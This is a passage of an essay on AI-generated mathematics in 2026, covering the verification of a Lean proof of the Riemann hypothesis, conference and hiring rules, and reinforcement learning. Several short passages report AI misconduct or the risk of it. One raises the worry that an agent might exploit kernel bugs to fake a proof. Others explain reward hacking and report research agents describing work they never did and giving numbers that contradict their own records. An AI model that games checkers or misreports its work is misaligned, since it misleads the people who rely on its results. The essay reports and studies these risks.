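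By contrast, Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech and other number theorists worked through the zeta paper themselves, and within two weeks Quanta Magazine reported that experts had unpacked it. Their work was easier because the proof relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered. It introduces no new concepts, and Dunn described it as a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". When an AI proof is built from familiar ideas, the frontier is still within specialists' reach. The Unique Games proof is a harder case because its code is unfamiliar.

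Experts and AI models shared the work of ranking the results. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, published a digest of some of the new results two days after the release, and described the zeta theorem as something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Aaronson picked out the complexity theory results he meant to follow. People mostly ranked the solutions by how much they had already cared about the problems, so neither the experts nor the AIs had to judge the importance of a new idea from scratch, which is the harder part of canonisation.

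Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on a mathematicians' blog, shows some of that harder work beginning. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from the study of randomness and motion. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. Recognising that two proofs share an idea is a step towards organising them, and here a person did it within two days. Sauer concluded that mathematicians who retreat to whatever still seems distinctively human will have a smaller and smaller role, which would worry the defenders of stewardship.

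Others in the collection were mourning. Xiaolei Wu opened the group theory section and found almost every major open problem in his field. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are worth making, but was sad that solving problems no longer set them apart. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the solved problems, thought it would take months to check and digest them. He described open problems as a resource mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries to give their work structure and goals, and he accused OpenAI of being willing to wash that structure away.

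Wilton's point about the resource is reasonable, but it's hard to turn into a rule. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release because mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson thinks this position is untenable, because anyone is free to solve an open problem and the public gains nothing from keeping it unsolved.

Reading all the papers is still feasible. If a specialist needed a month for each one, 722 papers would take about 60 years of work, which 60 specialists could finish in one year. This assumes that they have the right expertise, that they are willing, and that OpenAI doesn't publish hundreds more papers in the meantime. In the long run, it matters more that AI papers already depend on one another. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta theorem, which had also led to a follow-up paper outside the release. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks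 whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its solution uses two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. A reader who wants to understand that solution now has to get through three AI papers, which lengthens the path described in the fifth cope.

Gasarch expects people to eventually read, correct and rewrite the proofs, and says nearly every step "will take time". He also cites Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalisation doesn't correspond to the proof in ordinary language. Where the two differ, someone studying the written proof is studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked, though the mismatch needn't cast doubt on the theorem.

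### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI had taken advice before publishing. It announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an external board. They instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, as the group explains in its own *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Another member, Hairer (2026), stresses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they take no money and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from keeping confidences.

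The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. Where a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants the usual procedure: a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Most of the advice is about results that nobody understands yet. The table compares it with what OpenAI did a week later:

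| Advice | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite the source of every idea | Moshkovitz found the citations "often irrelevant and confusing"; OpenAI promised to do better next time |
| Have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional, friendly paper | Wilton found that quality varied wildly |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own on GitHub, with a procedure for revisions |
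| Publish the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Prompts and summaries for ten results; an average for the computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | About 300 papers |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed on and how the lab chose them | The number of attempted problems |
| Pay for human understanding, through existing nonprofits | A promise of workshops and conferences |

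OpenAI followed the advice best where it only had to publish a number or a file. It did worst on citation and exposition, though the group thought current models could easily improve both. The members evidently expect AI to do part of the teaching that the third cope reserves for people, but they insist that mathematicians, not AI companies, should direct how human understanding develops.

They also asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI in effect declined, writing in October that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics, though it was working towards releasing this one.

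### STOC's videos

Conferences were already facing a smaller version of the same problem. In September, before the release, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, announced experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets people write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. They can't answer questions after a talk, which defeats much of the purpose of a meeting.

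The 99 members of the programme committee debated the rules and adopted them by vote. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Authors must be human and give their names, and the submissions are public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but reviewers must use it to support their own judgement, not replace it.

The most unusual rule requires an author to explain the paper in a 20-to-30-minute video, covering why the problem matters, how the proof works and where the difficulties lay. AI can help make the slides but can't give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

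Submissions rose despite the limit. The two previous meetings each drew about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list for that meeting has 1,665. If every paper needs three reviews, each committee member would have to write about 50, unless outside reviewers take a share. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also grew, from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

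Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises some fair objections. The limit of five could hurt students whose supervisor publishes a lot and runs out of places. A video may disadvantage people whose first language isn't English, and could introduce biases about how an author looks or sounds. But Fortnow thinks the videos will show whether at least one author understands the paper, and add some friction for people who produce papers with a few prompts.

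The video tests whether an author understands the proof, but not who discovered it. An author who got the entire proof from an AI and then spent a month learning it properly should pass, while someone who found a proof alone but explains it badly could fail. The committee has in effect decided that a theorist's contribution to a conference is to vouch for a result, say why it matters and answer questions about it.

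### Hiring on three papers

Hiring committees have a similar problem, since they can no longer learn much about a candidate from a long list of theorems. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test how well the candidate understands those works, for example with a "chalk talk" at a blackboard.

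A theorem from June 2026 still counts as evidence that its author can prove theorems, but one from after the cut-off date counts only as something to question the candidate about. The proposal treats proof as a skill that AI has made easy to come by and understanding as one that is still scarce.

That may not last either. If AI tutors are about as good as human ones, a candidate could get intensive coaching on three papers before an interview, and a committee would have to ask about connections and open questions that the coaching hadn't covered. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their own research, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about that. He trusts AI disclosures and recommendation letters less, because people will word their disclosures carefully once jobs depend on them, and AI now seems to write many of the letters.

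Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says judging people on a few papers is already common in Europe, where the German and Dutch research agencies and the British national assessment all limit how much work they consider. Europeans adopted the practice because counting papers was a bad way to judge people long before AI made papers easy to produce.

Both sets of rules fit the idea of mathematicians as stewards, which Etingof and Gerovitch were defending the same month, but they do little to refute Borretti. Mathematicians wrote the rules for jobs and conference places that already exist, and naturally described a mathematician as someone who does the work mathematicians can still do. Deans and governments will decide whether universities pay for as many such people.

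Young mathematicians need to know soon what committees will reward. In September, Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, used *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) to ask hiring committees to state in that season's job listings which activities they expect to stay valuable, and to hire accordingly. A month later, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, agreed that incentives must change and urged departments to act at once on whatever they could. It also called for mathematicians to build curated collections of results and to give exposition a proper place in publishing, which would make canonisation recognised work. STOC will tell its authors on 1 February 2027 which papers it has accepted. FOCS, the other main theory conference, is still surveying its members on what to do, and the survey closes on 4 January.

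## November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis proved in 17 million lines of code

On Friday 20 November, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page statement and a 14-part Lean library that proves the Riemann hypothesis on his website. He had found the proof with an internal version of Claude, and he published no conventional paper. Volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). The code runs to about 17 million lines. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

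Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's zeta paper had ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Alpöge's proof rules them out everywhere in the strip except on the central line, and it does the same for Dirichlet *L*-functions. In his reply to the sixth cope, Borretti predicts mathematics that works and that nobody understands, and the proof came closer to this than any earlier result.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

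Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, he supplied the plan. He had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a part of the real problem where they might also work together. Claude had the technical mastery he lacked and, he writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he knows little about one of the main subjects the proof relies on, and that parts of his description paraphrase summaries that "might make zero sense".

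The timeline in his statement, which Claude compiled, starts on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's mass release. The proof came together late on Sunday 15 November. One clue was an argument about Siegel zeros that OpenAI had published. Alpöge recognised it as a weaker relative of the method he wanted to adapt.

So an expert gave this work mathematical direction. In August, an earlier version of Claude had worked on the same hypothesis with only encouragement from Jarred Sumner, and Anthropic reported a record share of zeros on the critical line but no proof. The comparison slightly supports the second cope, but the November model may have been much stronger, and nobody has tried it with only encouragement. The account of the November work also comes from Alpöge himself, who works for Anthropic but gave himself less credit than he could have.

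### How the proof works, in outline

Mathematicians proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. It can be used to estimate, for a prime *q*, how many pairs (*x*, *y*) of whole numbers from 0 to *q* − 1 make *y*² and *x*³ + *x* + 1 leave the same remainder after division by *q*. For nearly every prime, the count is within 2√*q* of *q*. When *q* is 101, for example, there are between 81 and 121 pairs.

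In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove results like this. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counting repeats. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a root repeated many times at every point he wanted to count. If there are *N* points and each is a root repeated *m* times, then *mN* can't exceed *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*. A larger *m* gives a tighter bound.

To show that a root repeats, one checks that the polynomial's derivatives are zero there too. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so it was hard to see what multiplicity could mean for the original hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Claude proposed that for a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain should have about √*X* links, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million.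 Alpöge thought this line alone would astonish mathematicians.

The sum in question is a weighted count of primes:

$$G(x)=\sum_{n\le x}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{x}{n}-1\right)-x\log x+(1+\gamma)x.$$

Here Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. The last two terms remove the part of the sum that grows smoothly, which leaves the irregularity of the primes. If the hypothesis holds, *G*(*x*) grows no faster than √*x*. A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually make *G*(*x*) oscillate with an amplitude of about *x*^0.6.

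*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean code, divides the argument into 14 components and three main stages. The first stage establishes an upper bound only slightly above √*x* for a combination of such sums, over intervals from some number *Y* to *Y*^1.5, such as from a million to a billion. These intervals occur for arbitrarily large *Y*. The second stage shows that any zero to the right of the central line would violate this bound. The third uses the symmetry of the zeros to rule out any to the left.

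A specialist in analytic number theory could probably follow the last two stages fairly easily. Nearly all the difficulty is in the ceiling. Tao wrote that the argument seemed to use the full power of recent work on the Langlands programme, a huge network of links between number theory and symmetric functions. Wiles's theorem about curves and modular forms, which proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is part of that programme.

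### The four checks

Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions for judging an AI-generated Lean proof. People had reason to ask them, because for about 38 of the October papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, answers the four questions in turn.

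Alpöge's main theorem states the Riemann hypothesis using the short definition already in mathlib. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that definition long before there was a proof to check.

Checking that the library compiles takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that all the files compiled without errors. Sutherland's build finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, according to his log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

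A library could, by mistake or deception, define its own "zeta function" that is never zero and prove a worthless theorem under the name "Riemann hypothesis". To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement of the hypothesis and imports only mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

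Several checkers went through every step of the proof, and none rejected it. Volunteers first exported the proof as about 62 gigabytes of plain data, so that malicious code hidden in the library couldn't interfere. One checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. In another, five files hit a time limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions.

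The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Sutherland put the chance that anything was fishy at approximately zero, according to Maier.

### A checker that comes with a proof

Lean's reliability depends on its kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. The usual precaution is to run other checkers, written by different people in different languages, in the hope that they won't share a mistake. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that this began to look inadequate during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs and people found several in Lean's kernel and in the other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to. But such an exploit would have been hard to spot in 17 million lines that nobody had read.

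Extra checkers also can't protect against a flaw in Lean's logic itself. If its rules allowed a contradiction, the 36 checkers now in a public collection could all be free of bugs and still accept the same false proof.

Breitner began working on a remedy in July, while on leave before the birth of his first child. He asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step in set theory, a simpler and older system. Whenever the checker replaced one expression with another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. This version could handle a sizeable part of mathlib but was too slow to be practical, so he dropped it. He then created con-leche, a checker with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof covers every run, so con-leche doesn't need a new one each time. Sutherland timed it at 3 minutes and 15 seconds on the Riemann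 export.

The guarantee still assumes that set theory is consistent, but so does nearly all of mathematics. Once con-leche had accepted the proof, a serious mistake was most likely to be in the statement of the theorem.

### The lines a person has to read

A shortened version of the proof, released on 25 November, comes with instructions on which lines a person must read to trust it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in those lines in turn and shows what that condition excluded.

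Mathlib's statement excludes the trivial zeros, which would otherwise be counterexamples, and the number 1. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe their work on the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Loeffler's first version didn't exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Mathlib gives the zeta function an artificial value at 1, about −0.977. If that value had happened to be 0, the first version would have been false for that reason alone. Since it isn't 0, excluding 1 makes no difference.

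The statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions are Alpöge's own, so fewer people had examined them. One covers zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. It would have been false if it had also covered zeros with real part 0, because one of these functions is the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 2^(−*s*), and that factor is zero at *s* = 0 and at every integer multiple of about 9.06*i*.

A mistake of that kind would at least have come to light, because Lean would never have accepted a proof. The same is true of Buzzard's example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too weak. If the formal hypothesis had covered only zeros up to some enormous height, it could have been provable, and every checker would have accepted the proof. A person has to check that the statement contains no such limit, which here means reading about twenty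 lines and trusting the mathlib definitions they use.

### The fluid equations, with no outside force

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This was the case many experts had cared about in September, when OpenAI's agents needed a contrived force to get blowup. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof for the Euler equations, where OpenAI's agents had already found unforced blowup. Both proofs relied heavily on AI, and both have Lean versions.

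The Navier–Stokes proof looks for a flow that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales. Suppose that in each round the pattern shrinks to half its size and the fluid moves twice as fast. The equations then require each round to take a quarter of the time of the last. If the first takes one second, all of them together take

$$1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots=\tfrac43$$

seconds, so the speed doubles infinitely often before the clock reaches 1.34. A computer can find a flow that almost does this. The rest of the proof shows that an exact solution must lie close to the approximate one. A much easier argument of the same type shows that 2 has a square root between 1.414 and 1.415, because the square of the first number is a little under 2 and the square of the second a little over.

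Tao ranked the day's three results from most to least "digested". The Euler proof came first because it is a paper that people can read. The Navier–Stokes paper came second. He called it technically readable and said its strategy was broadly clear and followed one of the routes experts had expected, but that it still needed a professional write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

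Another useful test is how well an author can explain a proof to a colleague. In September, Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas of his forced Euler proof to Tao over the phone, which Tao (2026) called refreshing after so much communication through AI. In November, nobody could explain the whole Riemann proof that way, not even Alpöge, according to Maier.

Tao had worried about the fluid problems for this reason. On 3 September Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes question matters little for weather forecasting or other practical work, where engineers already know what their methods can do. He valued it as a source of new mathematics and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could contaminate that source. The readable Euler paper suggests that heavy use of AI needn't do so if the authors rework its output.

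### Three senses of understanding

A person can know that a theorem is true, follow each step of its proof, or grasp why it holds. AlphaProof's Olympiad solution showed how the last two come apart, since anybody can check the steps and still wonder where *ab* + 1 came from. They come apart in the other direction when someone learns the idea of a proof from a lecture and skips the details. In early December the three results stood roughly like this:

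| | Knowing that it is true | Following each step | Grasping why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Lean proof | Specialists can, from the paper | Specialists can, from the paper |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean proof | Possible, but the paper needs rewriting | The strategy is broadly clear |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof, accepted by several other checkers | No complete account in ordinary mathematics | An outline, with the main estimate still obscure |

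For many purposes the first column is enough. Theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis now hold outright, including those that needed more than October's weaker result. One consequence arrived within two days. Robin's inequality puts a limit on the sum of a number's divisors:

$$\sigma(n)<e^{\gamma}\,n\log\log n\qquad\text{for every } n>5040.$$

For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,878. Mathematicians knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and somebody had already formalised the connection. Volunteers combined that code with Alpöge's library to produce a checked proof. They did not need to understand why the hypothesis is true. Borretti makes this point in his reply to the sixth cope, though in this case no firm was saving money by doing without that understanding.

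De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude haven't produced one. The complaint is reasonable, but it concerns the second and third columns. Refusing to call the Lean library a proof doesn't make anybody less sure of the theorem, and Borretti predicted certainty without insight. Buzzard made the complaint without redefining "proof" when he said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

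A readable proof can also be wrong. On 20 November Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Roughly eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that a number of readers, with help from AI models, had reported problems in the proof.

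### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge tried to produce a written version. In his statement he said it was more than 250,000 pages long and called it a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". Its first theorem opened by explaining that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Three days later he said on X that the figure had been a "joke" and that he had been trying to make the text as long as possible because he couldn't make it readable anyway. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Page count is a poor measure of how hard the mathematics is, since a program could stretch even a school algebra textbook to 60,000 pages.

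Alpöge also expected somebody to simplify the proof drastically, perhaps at once. In the first attempt, a group of volunteers looked for code that the final theorem never used. They found that deleting it would remove only about 8% of the library, and the shortened version wouldn't compile. Their analysis also showed that the final argument takes up just 6.6% of the original. Most of the rest builds tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had added to mathlib.

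Then on 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted *grh-lean*, which he had written with colleagues and Claude. They had rewritten the proof instead of trimming it. The Chinese news report Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, gives these sizes:

| | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17.4 million | about 175,000 |
| Sernau's readable edition | about 300,000 | 801 |
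| Sernau's compact edition | about 76,000 | 792 |

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but an ordinary 12-core computer that already has mathlib can build the new version in an hour or two. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels, including con-leche, accepted the compact edition on 26 November. The readable edition has guides and extensive explanatory text, whereas the original had almost no comments.

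At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 23 years of full-time reading, and the readable edition about five months. Nobody could read it that fast, and a reader would first need to know much of modern number theory, but a determined group could now follow every step. This also bears on Borretti's reply to the fifth cope, that the frontier will move out of reach. Exposition shortened this part of the path to the frontier by a factor of more than 50 in five days, with AI doing much of the work, though lines of code are a poor measure of years of study.

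Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has made the most progress on an account of the proof in ordinary mathematics. He wrote a guide to the zeta case with Claude, Codex and Gemini, posting a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, and leaves all 13 to be proved later. It also works through the simplest case in full.

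Such guides may not match the Lean proof, a problem Bastounis and his colleagues pointed out in the written version of OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only Lean, but anyone who writes up his proof will face it, especially if AI drafts the text. Rubinstein at least labels what he takes from the Lean code and what he hasn't proved.

Nobody knows how long the rest will take. Scott Aaronson expects years. Tao also expects understanding the proof to take some time, but notes that mathematicians can put questions to a human author, which they couldn't do for most of OpenAI's results. Theorems often become easier to understand after the first proof. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published an almost complete argument that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. It was 500 pages long, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik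 Abel proved the same theorem in six pages in 1824. Alpöge's proof might never be shortened that much, but two weeks without anyone understanding it is very weak evidence that people can't.

Mathematicians are evidently willing to try to understand the proof, although Borretti predicted that nobody would turn up to learn frontier mathematics. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of them crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

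## The essay's two qualifications: progress could stall, or people could stop it

Nearly everything that AI added to mathematics between August and November was a proof, a counterexample or a formalisation, all of which a computer can in principle check. Borretti thinks the best argument against his forecast may be that reinforcement learning, the training method behind the recent gains, might not generalise, so progress could be slower in "domains that are intuitive or unformalizable". He replies that this may be true, but that companies are spending billions of dollars on the problem, and thousands of very clever people and increasingly clever models are working on it. He then asks how long "this cope" will last, in effect adding the objection to his list of eight. His reply shows that people are trying hard, but effort doesn't guarantee fast progress, as fusion power shows after seventy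 years of money and clever people.

### How a model learns from a checker

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored well. If the program is Lean, the score *r* is 1 for a proof it accepts and 0 for anything else. In one common version, what counts is how far an attempt beats the average of its group of *G* attempts:

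$$A_i=r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j .$$

If Lean accepts two of eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

According to Asterisk's *automating math*, this kind of training suits games in narrow, closed worlds. AlphaGo could play against itself and learn from who won. Tasks like essay writing have no such clear-cut result, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, using pairs where people have said which one they prefer. The first model may then learn to raise its score without improving its work, which is known as reward hacking. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction that met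 a fixed list of criteria. Its score rose almost to the maximum, but a stronger model that compared its stories with the original model's found no consistent improvement.

### The parts of mathematics without a checker

| Work | What a program can check at once | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Whether the proof is correct | Whether anyone learns from it |
| Finding a counterexample | Whether it works | Whether the conjecture mattered |
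| Making a conjecture | Small cases | Whether it deserves years of work |
| Choosing a definition | Whether it makes formal sense | Whether it will be useful |
| Building a theory | Each theorem in it | Whether it makes the subject clearer |

Definitions may be the hardest of these to judge early. *What makes a theorem interesting?* tests how well one can predict which theorems and definitions mathlib's writers will list as the main ones. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same area, a simple statistical model picked the listed one 78% of the time, using only the statement, the proof and what the proof builds on. For definitions, the model was right 61% of the time and an AI judge 55%, barely better than chance. The best predictor for definitions was how much later work used them (68%), but nobody knows that when writing a definition. The judge was an open model from 2024,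 and a current one might do better.

A model trained on proofs could still learn to produce good definitions, because a definition that makes a hard proof possible shares in the reward for the proof. Bessis got no credit for his definitions until one of them helped him settle a well-known conjecture, and a training program would have rewarded that definition at the same point. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a code that specialists had never seen, presumably included because it worked. But somebody had already posed that problem in 2002. A definition that only makes an old subject easier to think about earns no reward from Lean. As a crude start, developers could reward definitions that shorten many existing proofs.

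dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, describes the same unevenness from the user's side. The pseudonymous blogger can often get in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates an overall gain in productivity of only about 50%, because AI is still bad at some of the steps. A gain of 50% means the work takes two thirds as long as before. If the steps AI is good at are now almost instant, a better theorem prover can't do much about the remaining two thirds.

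### The "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a test that all three helped run.

For that test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

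The agents had started with much the same ideas as the human researchers. They tested those ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, decided they were false, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Those systems pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another agent, built on a different company's model, failed in nearly all the same ways.

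Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to compare it with. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which other models had surpassed by December. A single test in August can't show that a gap is growing, because that takes at least two measurements, though Motwani and colleagues also say that it has widened.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar result. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on unpublished research directions from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent described work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Lean would immediately catch equivalent errors in a proof.

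Some of what looks like a gap between checkable and uncheckable work may be a gap between short, familiar tasks and long, unfamiliar ones. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though the task had a fairly clear score. OpenAI's figures for its own agents, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, are similarly uneven. The agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, yet fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one category, although coding is supposed to be their strength.

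### Does the training carry over?

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the objection more directly. They trained copies of a small model in different ways, with 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised competition mathematics with an automatic checker. Another practised open-ended conversation with a reward model and never saw a correct answer to anything. These are their scores in percent, where the last two columns measure how often a judge preferred the model's replies to those of a fixed rival:

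| Training | Competition maths | Programming | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation by 45% as much as training on conversation did on one test, and 71% as much on the other, so reinforcement learning can generalise to some extent. But the gains levelled off. A similar model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored about the same in conversation as the one trained on mathematics.

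The last row matters more for Borretti's forecast. Training on conversation improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. A developer who wants a model with good judgement can therefore train for it directly, if a usable score exists, rather than hope it will emerge from training on proofs.

Motwani and colleagues found a way to keep such a score usable for longer. A model can recognise the better of two stories more easily than it can write a good one, so they had a frozen copy of the original model compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, the method added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight, so the target kept changing. Earlier methods stopped helping within a few hundred steps, but this one kept working past 1,000. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The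 method also improved answers to health questions, and it needed no new human judgements or stronger model as a teacher.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes another attempt, in which the reward model learns to recognise expert writing. These attempts support Borretti's point that people are working on the problem and making progress. But the models that Yin's and Motwani's groups trained were tiny by current standards, and pleasant conversation and short fiction are very different from a theory that reorganises algebra. Learning to recognise quality also requires that the quality be visible on inspection. The AI judge could barely detect it in definitions, so a model trained on its judgments would have learned very little.

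Borretti's condition is that AI keeps progressing as it has for about six years. By the available measures, progress has been speeding up. dynomight considered language models toys in 2024 and "interesting toys" in the summer of 2025, but was reacting with "holy god" by early 2026. TasteVal also found that AI's skill at choosing experiments improved faster from December 2025. Neither shows whether AI is getting better at building theories, and until someone finds a way to measure that, progress there could stall for years without anyone noticing.

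### Babylon, London and the checklist

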